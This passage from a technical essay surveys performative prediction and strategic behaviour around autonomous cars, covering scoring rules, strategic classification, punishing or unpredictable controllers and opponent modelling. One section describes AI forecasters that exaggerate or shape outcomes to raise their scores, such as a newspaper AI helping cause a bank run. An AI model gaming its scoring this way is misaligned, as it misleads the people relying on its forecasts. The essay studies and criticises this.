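As before, ε is the sensitivity and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. L_z is an upper bound on how much the loss changes per unit change in the observed behaviour.

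The proof compares the two predictors on the behaviour that the stable one causes. Let d be the distance between the predictors. The stable predictor has the lowest loss on that behaviour, so switching to the optimal one raises the loss by at least γd²/2. The optimal predictor can make up for this only by causing behaviour on which its loss is lower. But the behaviour shifts by at most εd, which lowers the loss by at most L_zεd. So γd²/2 is at most L_zεd, which gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

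In the biased-coin example, the stable and optimal values of θ were 0.083 apart. With ε = 0.2, γ = 2 and L_z = 1 if θ stays between 0 and 0.5, the theorem bounds this distance at 0.2, which is loose but still informative. Perdomo and colleagues also bound the difference in loss. Their formula gives 0.44 here, while the true difference is 0.004. A forecaster that always answers 50% has a loss of only 0.25, so this bound gives the firm no information even though the feedback is weak.

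A loss that reflects safety loosens the bound further. Such a loss should jump when a 10-centimetre change in a pedestrian's position turns a near miss into a collision, and that jump makes L_z very large. Even a tight bound would apply only to the loss that the firm chose. If that loss is forecast error, a predictor close to the optimum forecasts well, but the theorem does not limit the number of collisions.

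### When the stable point is the worst one

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where the only stable predictor has the highest performative risk of any predictor. In this example, the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2.

As an example, suppose θ is the effort, from 0 to 1, that a car puts into signalling its intentions, and z is the attention that pedestrians pay to the signals. Signalling only helps if people look, so its benefit is θ times z. Its cost grows with the square of θ. With β and γ set to 1 and ε to 0.75, a firm that takes people's attention as given does best by setting θ equal to z, which is three-quarters of its previous effort. If the firm starts at full effort, its effort falls to 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and on towards zero, and pedestrians' attention falls towards zero with it.

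Once people have adjusted, the loss is −0.25θ². Over successive updates it rises from −0.25 at full effort to −0.14, then −0.08, and finally 0, the worst possible value, even though each update was the best choice for the latest data. The distance theorem doesn't help here, because its bound of 1.5 is larger than the whole range of θ, which is 1.

In this example, retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, but the stable point is the worst one whenever ε is above γ/(2β). Between these limits, retraining reliably leads to the worst outcome. Miller and colleagues prove that, below γ/(2β), the performative risk is bowl-shaped, provided that blending two predictors causes behaviour that gives no higher loss than a blend of the behaviours each causes alone. A stable predictor in the interior of the allowed range then can't be the worst. They designed the example to make a point, and nobody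 has shown that traffic resembles it, but it does show that convergence isn't evidence of a good predictor.

### Accurate forecasts of a collective failure

People on a street also depend on one another. A busy junction keeps moving only if enough drivers wait instead of blocking it, and each driver would rather that others did the waiting. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts in a game with this structure, the collective risk dilemma.

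Each player starts with an endowment B and either cooperates, at a cost of cB, or defects at no cost. If at least a fraction T of the group cooperates, disaster is averted. Otherwise, everyone has a probability r of losing the endowment. In the main simulations, B is 1, c is 0.2 and r is 0.4. A defector therefore expects 1 if the group succeeds and 0.6 if it fails, while a cooperator expects 0.8 or 0.4. Cooperating gains a player 0.2 if it brings the group exactly to the threshold and loses them 0.2 otherwise.

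A central predictor publishes a forecast of every player's action. How much a player relies on it depends on trust, τ, the probability the player gives to the forecast being a better account of the neighbours than the player's own expectation. After each round, players update by Bayes' rule:

new τ = τF / (τF + (1 − τ)E)

F and E are the probabilities that the forecast and the player's own expectation, respectively, gave to what the neighbours did. Suppose a player with trust τ = 0.5 expects a neighbour to cooperate with probability 0.8, while the forecast gives 0.3. If the neighbour defects, F is 0.7 and E is 0.2, so trust rises to 0.78. If the neighbour cooperates, trust falls to 0.27. The player then cooperates if the trust-weighted chance of being the one missing contributor exceeds c/r.

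To isolate the effect of retraining, Góis and colleagues fix trust at 1 and put all players in a single group. Suppose there are 100 players, of whom 50 must cooperate. If the first forecast is that 70 will, every player expects at least 69 others to cooperate, decides that one more is unnecessary, and defects. The retrained predictor then forecasts no cooperation, and its forecasts are correct from then on. A first forecast of 49 makes the 51 predicted defectors cooperate, but the next forecast is then 51, and everyone defects. Cooperation continues only if the first forecast is exactly 50. If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, retraining ends with no cooperators in 100 of 101 cases.

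Their theorem gives the general result. Outside a few special combinations of group size and threshold, retraining settles within two steps, and the probability of ending with no cooperators is at least 1 − O(1/N), so the chance of escape shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of players N. With the payoffs above, the group of 100 expects a total of 60 after the collapse and 90 with exactly 50 cooperators. The forecast is perfectly accurate in both states, so a predictor judged on accuracy has no reason to favour either. (Góis and colleagues call any state below the threshold a minimum of welfare. Strictly, 49 wasted contributions would be worse than none.)

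In simulations with 20 players on a network, trust started at 0.5 and changed over 20 rounds. Predictors trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was as low as 0.2 or 0.3. Predictors trained for group success did better but forecast less accurately, which lowers trust. In a three-player version, the best policy for welfare at some discount rates occasionally issued an accurate forecast that let the group fail, in order to regain trust.

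The collapse depends on players who cooperate only when they expect their choice to decide the outcome, but real drivers also hold back out of habit, courtesy or fear of a fine. People also can't see a car's forecast, so they respond only to its driving. This weakens the analogy, though if a fleet predicts that everyone will block the junction and drives accordingly, its driving still shapes what other drivers expect.

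### Forecasters that gain from making people predictable

Retraining at least treats people's behaviour as given, but a forecaster trained to maximise its score while allowing for its own influence can also make their behaviour easier to forecast.

Forecasters are usually scored with proper scoring rules, under which an honest probability earns the best expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this breaks down when it can. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p of a bank run, and readers withdraw money accordingly. The true probability becomes

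p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

When the forecast probability of a run is 10%, 60% or 90%, the run happens with that probability. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each earn 0.82 on average and one of 60% earns 0.52, because outcomes near certainty are easier to forecast. A forecast of 100% earns the most, 0.89, even though it exaggerates the risk. It helps to cause the run, which then happens 94.6% of the time.

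The optimal predictor in the coin example exaggerated in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues find that, for two outcomes and a response slope of up to 0.5, the worst error is half the slope, so a slope of 0.2 allows an error of 10 percentage points. With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but only by making accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, such as crossing, waiting and turning back, no proper rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and built a class of rules for two outcomes that avoids it.

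In a self-driving car, the danger arises when one training process adjusts both the forecaster and the driving to reduce forecast error. If the car never yields, pedestrians soon stop stepping out in front of it. Its forecasts then become nearly perfect, but older people may have stopped using the street.

A safety engineer should therefore want a stable forecaster, because its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so a safety margin can be based on them. The engineer should optimise the choice of controller instead, with harm as the loss. This requires deciding what counts as harm and how to weigh a pedestrian's delay against a passenger's. Góis and colleagues acknowledge that this brings moral judgements into the design, but they argue that maximising accuracy isn't neutral either.

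Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose forecasting the outcome separately for each action that the forecast might prompt. For example, "If the car brakes, the pedestrian crosses with probability 80%; if it keeps its speed, 5%" remains correct whatever the car then does, provided the forecast affects the pedestrian only through the car's action. This condition fails if pedestrians have learned the car's general policy and respond to that policy as well as to the car's current action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to elicit correct forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which action the car takes.

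### Offsetting behaviour

The conflict example assumed that people cancel out a safety improvement by taking more risks. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and they have argued about its size for half a century.

In the 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks afterwards. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion he stated most confidently, that the rules had not affected the highway death rate. He argued that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

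Critics soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

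All of this work relies on estimates of what the death rate would have been without the rules. The Munich taxi trial described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures* had a much better design. Researchers assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so the driver can still steer. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

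In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans found no overall difference in crash rates between cars with and without antilock brakes. An earlier analysis had predicted 10 to 15% fewer severe crashes if every German car had the brakes. But the types of crash did differ, and the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm without reducing the overall crash rate.

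Some of the missing benefit may have come from people using the brakes badly, as well as from risk-taking. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that women driving cars with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women driving cars without them. The gap shrank as their knowledge of the brakes improved, and the best-informed reported about as many accidents as drivers without the brakes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reported that an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes had almost cancelled the benefit for passenger cars, and began a research programme because it didn't know the cause.

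Incentives probably matter as well. A study of Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers are paid to use any spare safety to go faster, an incentive most pedestrians don't have.

Given the evidence, partial offsetting is a sensible starting assumption, but a firm has to test for complete offsetting. Nearly all of the evidence concerns drivers responding to their own cars, however. The people around an autonomous car may respond less, because they notice less of what has changed, or more, because its caution has no downside for them.

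### A checklist for the settled state

- Who bears the risk? Evans compared seven General Motors models from just before and just after anti-lock brakes became standard. On wet roads, the brakes cut the risk of hitting the car ahead by 32% (standard error 8) and raised the risk of being struck from behind by 30% (standard error 14). A car that stops shorter can pass danger to the driver behind even if nobody changes their habits. The firm should count injuries separately for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and following drivers, including crashes that its own car never touches.

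- Has traffic merely stopped? A margin so wide that the car gets stuck can produce an excellent collision rate. So can a street that people have given up crossing. The firm should count completed trips and completed crossings, and compare the number of people on foot with the number before deployment.

- Are there several equilibria? In the bank-run example, retraining from a forecast of 55% leads to 10%, and retraining from 65% leads to 90%. The firm should start its simulations from very different margins and forecasts, and see whether they end in the same place. If they don't, it should choose its first version for where that version leads.

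- What happens on the way there? Suppose the settled state will have one collision a month fewer than the old controller, but the transition lasts six months and causes three extra collisions a month. The firm then needs 18 months in the settled state to make up for the 18 extra collisions, and any update that unsettles people in that time starts the count again.

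## Choosing a controller with the response in mind

Recalibration adjusts a controller to what people have already done. A firm can instead act as the leader in a Stackelberg game, predicting how people would respond to each controller it might deploy and committing to the one that would do the least harm after they respond. To do this, the firm needs to model why people respond as well as measure how much they do.

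### Publishing a rule that people will try to meet

The best-developed theory of this kind is strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

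In their model, a designer publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects each person based on their features x. A person can change x to y at a cost c(x, y), and does so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth to them. The designer knows the cost function. The best classifier is the one that, after everyone has made their changes, most often makes the correct decision for each person's original features.

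Finding the best classifier is easy if each set of features has a price and people pay only the difference, as when a family with 50 books buys 50 more to reach 100. The designer can then use a threshold on the price, working out who would pay to reach each candidate threshold and choosing the one with the fewest errors. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies how hard it is to find a classifier that is only locally optimal, or only stable.

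In an invented example, a car yields early to drivers who seem unlikely to stop. It gives each driver an aggressiveness score from 0 to 2, based on speed and acceleration. Drivers' true scores are spread evenly over that range, and only those with a true score of 1 or more won't stop. A driver's payoff rises by 1 if the car yields and falls by 2 for each unit of feigned aggression, so a driver will feign up to 0.5 units.

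If the car yields at a score of 1, drivers with true scores between 0.5 and 1 speed up enough to reach it, and the car wrongly yields to a quarter of all drivers. The standard remedy is to raise the threshold to 1.5. Only drivers with a true score above 1 are willing to speed up enough to reach that, so the car yields to the right drivers.

But drivers between 1 and 1.5, who used to qualify without pretending, now have to exaggerate. There is as much feigned aggression as before, and it now comes from people who were already aggressive. The classifier makes no mistakes, but the street is more dangerous because half of all drivers now drive at a score of 1.5 or more, up from a quarter.

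Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, showed that stricter thresholds of this kind benefit the institution but burden the people it classifies. Loan applicants bear the burden of meeting the rule themselves, but on a street much of it falls on bystanders. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, add the harm that one agent's manipulation does to the others, and give conditions under which the agents settle into a single equilibrium. The designer in their model still minimises classification errors, so the harm matters only through its effect on what agents choose. A safety engineer has to include the harm in the loss that the controller is designed to minimise.

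In the invented case, a gradual rule does better. Suppose the chance that the car yields rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.7 to 1 at a score of 1.3. Feigning an extra 0.1 units then raises that chance by at most 17 percentage points, a gain of 0.17 against a loss of 0.2, so nobody feigns and the rule no longer gives anyone a reason to drive worse. The car makes the wrong choice in 7.5% of encounters, and it still has to brake for anyone it should have yielded to earlier.

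Keeping the rule secret is a poor alternative. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions, and a car reveals a decision at every junction. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that a designer who hides the rule also no longer knows what people believe it to be, and can go wrong by assuming they respond to the real rule.

### Rewarding people for becoming safer

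Unread books change only a signal, but a driver who leaves a longer gap in order to be let in has become safer. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between gaming the score, improving, and doing nothing. Improvement takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise the score further, and the results of both are uncertain.

Suppose an autonomous car lets drivers merge if their safety score reaches a threshold, and being let in gives a driver 1 unit of utility. Driving gently only when an autonomous car is near reduces the driver's utility by 0.2 and adds 10 or 20 points to the score with equal probability. Driving carefully all the time reduces utility by 0.4 and adds 20 or 40 points.

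| Points below the threshold | Net value of gaming | Net value of improving | Driver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Game |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Improve |
| 30 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Improve |
| 50 | −0.2 | −0.4 | Neither |

Raising the threshold by 5 points makes the first driver switch from gaming to improving. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh similarly find that a firm that anticipates the response tends to set a stricter threshold, which leads more unqualified people to improve. So a stricter rule makes the street safer when drivers have to show care to qualify, even though it made the street more dangerous when they had to show aggression. They also find that if a firm applies a fairness rule that equalises acceptance rates between groups without anticipating the response, it can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve.

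Which features a rule uses matters as much as how strict it is. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) separates features that cause the outcome from those that only accompany it. Whether a following driver can stop in time depends on their distance and speed, and on things the car can't see, such as their attention. A child seat in the back may go with careful driving, but it doesn't shorten the stopping distance. If the car pulled out more readily in front of drivers with child seats, people could qualify by buying one without being any better able to stop. If the car instead requires a gap long enough for even an inattentive driver to stop, anyone who changes their driving to qualify can stop in time.

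They prove that a rule using only causal features can reach zero error after people adapt, and that it keeps working if people later become willing to make larger changes. The proof requires that everyone whose outcome is in doubt is willing to change enough to leave the doubtful range. In the example, every driver who is too close must be willing to drop back. Ignoring the other features discards information that would be useful where people hardly adapt.

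A designer won't find such a rule by optimizing for accuracy alone. *Optimal classification with outcome performativity* (2025) shows that the most accurate rule can give the better outcome to the people least likely to deserve it, because the rule changes how people behave.

### Whoever updates more slowly leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that whether a firm leads or follows depends on how often it updates relative to how quickly people adapt, even if it announces its policy first. A firm that keeps one controller for a year leads if people adjust to it within weeks. If it retrains every night and people change their habits once a month, it follows, because it is responding to their behaviour. People then do best by choosing behaviour for the update it will trigger. Ride-share drivers have done this by logging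 off together until the pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares. Taxi drivers could try something similar on a fleet that adjusts its margins nightly.

Leading isn't always an advantage for the designer. In one of their examples, people shift a feature by up to 2 units to raise a predicted score, and the feature's true effect has size 1. When the designer leads, the manipulation adds 0.40 to the designer's loss and people gain 0.40. When people lead, they shift the feature by 1 unit instead of 2 because they know the designer will discount a feature they manipulate heavily. The added loss falls to 0.25, and people gain 0.50.

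This example doesn't establish that a car firm should follow. The loss in the example is prediction error, and the model treats the whole population as one player with a plan, although pedestrians don't plan as a group. A firm that follows also can't say in advance what behaviour its margin will have to cover.

Leading is slow, however. In the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the designer deploys slightly different versions of a model, waits for people to adapt to each, and moves towards the versions that do better. The guaranteed limit on the average excess loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of deployments, so halving it takes 16 times as many. With one deployment every three months, the limit would halve after four years and halve again after 64. Most of the search would therefore have to happen in simulation, using a model of people that may be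 wrong.

### When the designer has the wrong model of people

The 1.5 threshold in the yielding example assumes that feigned aggression costs drivers 2 per unit. If it really costs 1, drivers will feign twice as much, and the car will again wrongly yield to a quarter of them. If it costs 4, drivers with true scores between 1 and 1.25 won't feign enough to reach the threshold, so the car will fail to yield early to these drivers, who make up one in eight and aren't going to stop. Overestimating how much drivers will feign is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it.

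*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the designer knows what it costs people to change their features. The designer sees only the features that people present and learns over many rounds. The designer's average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier, given how people would have responded to that classifier. The paper assumes that only the people the classifier should reject are strategic, as when spammers adapt to a filter and honest senders don't. It also requires costs to grow more than proportionally with the size of the change, which rules out a constant cost of 2 per unit.

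A designer who learns over many rounds will make mistakes in the early ones. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) addresses settings where the designer must commit once and "even one bad round is unacceptable", which is much closer to the position of a firm for which a bad round means a collision.

A deeper problem is the assumption that people respond perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows how much the predicted outcome depends on this assumption. If everyone makes the change that benefits them most, they cluster at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no such cluster at 620, a common cut-off for the best loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants if an app guessed that they had high incomes. People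 who could see the app's formula usually changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. People who couldn't see it often didn't get the direction right.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if any fraction of people, however small, never adapt, a stable threshold no longer exists in their one-feature model. The yielding example shows why. Suppose 10% of drivers are honest, meaning they never feign, and the firm repeatedly resets its threshold to whatever best fits the latest data. The threshold starts at 1. Most of the drivers who pile up there are only pretending, so each update raises the threshold slightly to exclude them. As it rises, truly aggressive drivers make up more of the pile, while the honest aggressive drivers fall below the threshold. At about 1.24, the best fit becomes 1 again, so the threshold drops back and the cycle repeats. If everyone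 feigned, the threshold would settle at 1.25. With 1% honest drivers, it still climbs almost to 1.25 and falls back.

Assuming perfect responses also makes designers too strict. Among a broad class of models in which nobody puts more into gaming the rule than acceptance is worth to them, the perfect-response model leads to the highest threshold and the greatest burden on people who deserve acceptance. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose modeling each person as responding to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The crowd's response then changes smoothly, stable thresholds exist again, and the best threshold is lower. A firm using this model would also need to measure how large people's errors are.

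### Answering a bully on a one-lane bridge

Strategic classification mostly treats each person's response as a single choice. But people who meet the same car repeatedly can learn from how it treated them before, so the designer can also use that treatment to influence them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in an online game where a participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, 20 times. The car closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

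For 18 participants, the car was cautious and backed off the bridge whenever the participant forced their way on. For the other 37, it also backed off, but it punished the participant in the next round. It drove onto the bridge and blocked it for 18 seconds, honking, so that the participant could earn at most 2 cents. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

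Cooper and colleagues call this a Stackelberg punishment. It is the policy that earns the car the most while keeping the other driver's payoff below a chosen cap, assuming that driver responds as well as possible. With no cap, the car's best policy was to always take the bridge first. The harshest punishment was to block the bridge forever. In the simplified game they used for the calculation, crossing first was worth about 2 cents more than crossing second, so a punished round cost a driver several times what they had gained by bullying.

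About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 facing the cautious car bullied it again, compared with 17 of the 31 facing the punishing car (p = 0.0016). Most participants facing the punishing car stopped after a few rounds. Only 32% of participants facing the cautious car called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of those facing the punishing car. Most participants in both groups thought the car was fair (91% with the cautious car and 85% with the punishing one).

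The honking and the delay always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though participants mostly mentioned the delay in their comments. The idea is harder to apply on a street, because a real car usually doesn't meet the same person again straight away, as the car in the game always did. It would either punish a stranger or have to recognise and track individuals. It would also need to tell a bully from an older person who crosses slowly. Anyone stuck behind the car would have to wait the 18 seconds too.

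### Keeping people unsure what the car will do

To stop a car's influence from fading, Sagheb and colleagues replace its fixed model of drivers with a model of both the driver's current strategy, such as yielding or passing, and how that strategy changes in response to the car. One of their simulated drivers becomes assertive if the car has merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and cautious again after a crash. A planner with this model can account for how a merge today will affect the driver's behaviour next week.

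Planning over every possible change in a person's beliefs takes too much computation for many robots, so the researchers also tried a simpler controller that looks one step ahead and adds a bonus for actions that leave the person uncertain about the robot's goals. Eleven people crossed paths with a drone 25 times under this controller and 25 times under one that always yielded at the same distance. With the simpler controller, the drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. It spent significantly less time backing away from people, because they gave way to it more often.

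In the second study, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one, with 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each of three controllers. The first controller used the fixed model of drivers, the second added random noise to the first one's steering and acceleration, and the third planned with the model of changing drivers. By the end, only the third still slowed people down or crossed ahead of them. Noise probably failed because it left the underlying plan unchanged, so drivers could still expect the car to give way.

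The third controller had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy one on the highway. Participants found it the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. As in the researchers' earlier experiment, the statistical tests make the evidence from so few people look stronger than it is.

### Trading influence against trust

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of predictability as a drawback. Its controller estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the other driver believes that the car will yield. In its trust mode, the controller favours movements that clearly show that it intends to accommodate the driver. In its influence mode, it favours movements that keep the driver uncertain and lean slightly towards assertiveness. It switches to influence if fewer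 than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if the estimated belief exceeds 0.7, and switches back once neither is true.

Thirty people drove 20 merging encounters against each of three versions: one always in trust mode, one always in influence mode, and one that switched. Drivers took advantage of the trust version more and more as the encounters went on. The switching version held them back significantly better, and about as well as the influence version (p = 0.811 for the difference). Participants rated each version from 1 to 7:

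| Median rating | Always trust | Switching | Always influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted it to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Switching restored some of the trust lost under constant influence, but the median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and people felt as tense as they did under constant influence. Mun and colleagues also tested the switching version on a real vehicle, which successfully merged ahead of a human driver over 10 repeated encounters.

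Mun and colleagues simulated a car that was both assertive and predictable, and their simulated drivers exploited it as much as they exploited the trust version. This result follows from how they programmed the drivers, who became aggressive whenever they were sure what the car would do, even if they were sure it wouldn't yield. By contrast, the people on the one-lane bridge faced a car that signalled exactly what it would do, and many of them stopped bullying it.

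BAIT considers influence and trust only among plans that keep task cost, which includes collisions, within a limit. This is better than weighing collisions against influence, but the limit is weak. A plan passes if its average cost plus one standard deviation is within the limit, so if costs were normally distributed, a passing plan could exceed the limit up to 16% of the time. The calculation also relies on the controller's own forecast of the driver.

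Switching also creates a problem for calibration. The mode depends on how recent encounters went, so an encounter after several failed merges isn't exchangeable with one after several successes. A firm would have to calibrate a separate margin for each mode, using encounters recorded in that mode. Even then, drivers' behaviour may depend on which mode they met last.

### Whether a safety system should do this

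A pedestrian never agreed to take part in a firm's incentive scheme. The objection to punishing or unsettling people is that a system built to protect them shouldn't delay or frighten them for the firm's convenience. In the driving studies by Sagheb and colleagues, the car's objective was to slow the other driver down without crashing. Slowing a driver down improves safety only if that driver was going too fast.

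One reply is that no controller is neutral. Sagheb and colleagues note that a car which always yields can make drivers more aggressive, and a firm has this influence even if it ignores it. That is a good reason to study the influence and to hold the firm responsible for it, but it doesn't entitle the firm to steer people however it likes.

Another reply is that human drivers do the same. Cooper and colleagues point out that a driver merging onto a busy highway has to nose into the lane and make others slow down. But that driver shares the risk of a crash, while an empty car puts only other people at risk.

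A more useful distinction is whether the method would be defensible if explained publicly. The punishment on the bridge would be, because it followed a rule that anyone could learn, only delayed people, and worked better when people understood it, which is why Cooper and colleagues added the horn. A deliberately unpredictable controller could publish its probabilities too, but it would still work by withholding what a person most needs to know as a car approaches, which is whether the car will stop.

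A firm can respect the objection by keeping collision avoidance out of the incentive scheme. The car always brakes for a person in its path, and varies only how early it slows, whether it lets a driver in, and how quickly it moves off afterwards. This gives up most of the car's leverage, since people who are sure it will stop still have no reason to wait. Fines and barriers can discourage some of them, but the cars will sometimes have to wait for people who should have given way.

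## Facing an agent that models the controller

A rival firm's driving software might meet an autonomous car thousands of times a day, record every encounter and search the records for manoeuvres that make the car give way. This is called opponent modelling, which means building a predictive model of another agent from its past behaviour and using it to choose actions. The car's forecaster models the rival's software in the same way. Unlike a population that spends resources to change the features a rule uses, a single opponent can choose every action for its effect on this one controller.

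Most of the theory comes from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a value, the average payoff it can secure whatever the other does. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average payoff falls below that value when the opponent plays the best response to it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it may earn no more than the value even against an opponent who plays badly.

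### The price of trusting a forecast

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, averages 0 against any opponent. Now suppose a model of the opponent predicts rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. If the model is right, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, so the player risks losing 1 per round to gain 0.25.

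A cautious player could choose paper with probability w and otherwise pick a move at random. On average, this earns 0.25w per round if the forecast is right and loses w per round if the opponent switches to scissors. A player who will tolerate an average loss of 0.2 can set w to 0.2, but then gains only 0.05 per round if the forecast is right.

Mixing in this way earns only half of what the same risk could earn. Playing rock 5 times in 15, paper 8 times and scissors twice also loses at most 0.2 per round, but it earns 0.10 against the same forecast. It makes room for the extra paper by playing less scissors, the worst move against this opponent. It still plays rock a third of the time, which protects it if the opponent switches to scissors.

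McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its average payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game. Their player picks the ε-safe strategy that does best against the forecast. For the rock-heavy opponent, these are:

| Largest average loss (ε) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
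| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first third of the risk buys two-thirds of the gain.

McCracken and Bowling also adjust ε from round to round. It grows by an allowance of 1/t in round t, rises when the player does better than the value of the game, and falls when the player does worse. An opponent who always exploits the player as much as possible can therefore win no more than the sum of the allowances, about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

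They added this rule to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, one at a time, and replayed the tournament 50 times for each. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. Most of the benefit went to weak programs, which often met opponents they couldn't model. Playing at random, which nobody can exploit, came only 20th of 25 in the original tournament, so modelling clearly helps even when opponents are modelling too.

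### Restricted Nash response

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly takes too much computation in a large game. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) instead solve an altered game in which the opponent has to follow the forecast with probability p and can otherwise do anything. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the forecast. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the forecast than the restricted Nash response.

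In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player maximises

p × (gain if the forecast is right) − (1 − p) × (largest average loss)

Up to a loss of 0.33, each unit of risk gains the player 0.5, which is worthwhile only if p is above 2/3. Each further unit gains 0.125, which is worthwhile only if p is above 8/9. The player therefore picks moves at random until p reaches 2/3, then drops scissors, and plays only paper once p passes 8/9. An increase in p from 66% to 67% raises the possible loss from 0 to 0.33. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, found similar jumps in a game with five moves. A car that set p from its forecaster's confidence could change its driving just as abruptly, which would undermine any guarantee that depends on gradual responses. A direct limit on ε avoids these jumps, because the best strategy then changes smoothly.

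Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em poker. They watched each of seven programs play, typically for 5 million hands, and built a model from how often it took each action. They then computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model, choosing p so that the exploitability of the second was about 100. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. Two of the seven programs show the pattern:

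| Strategy | Against its target | Worst result against another program | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | – | 0 | 56 |

A60 is a poor program that loses to the near-equilibrium strategy. But it beat every best response except the one that targeted it, because a best response has no protection against anything its model doesn't predict.

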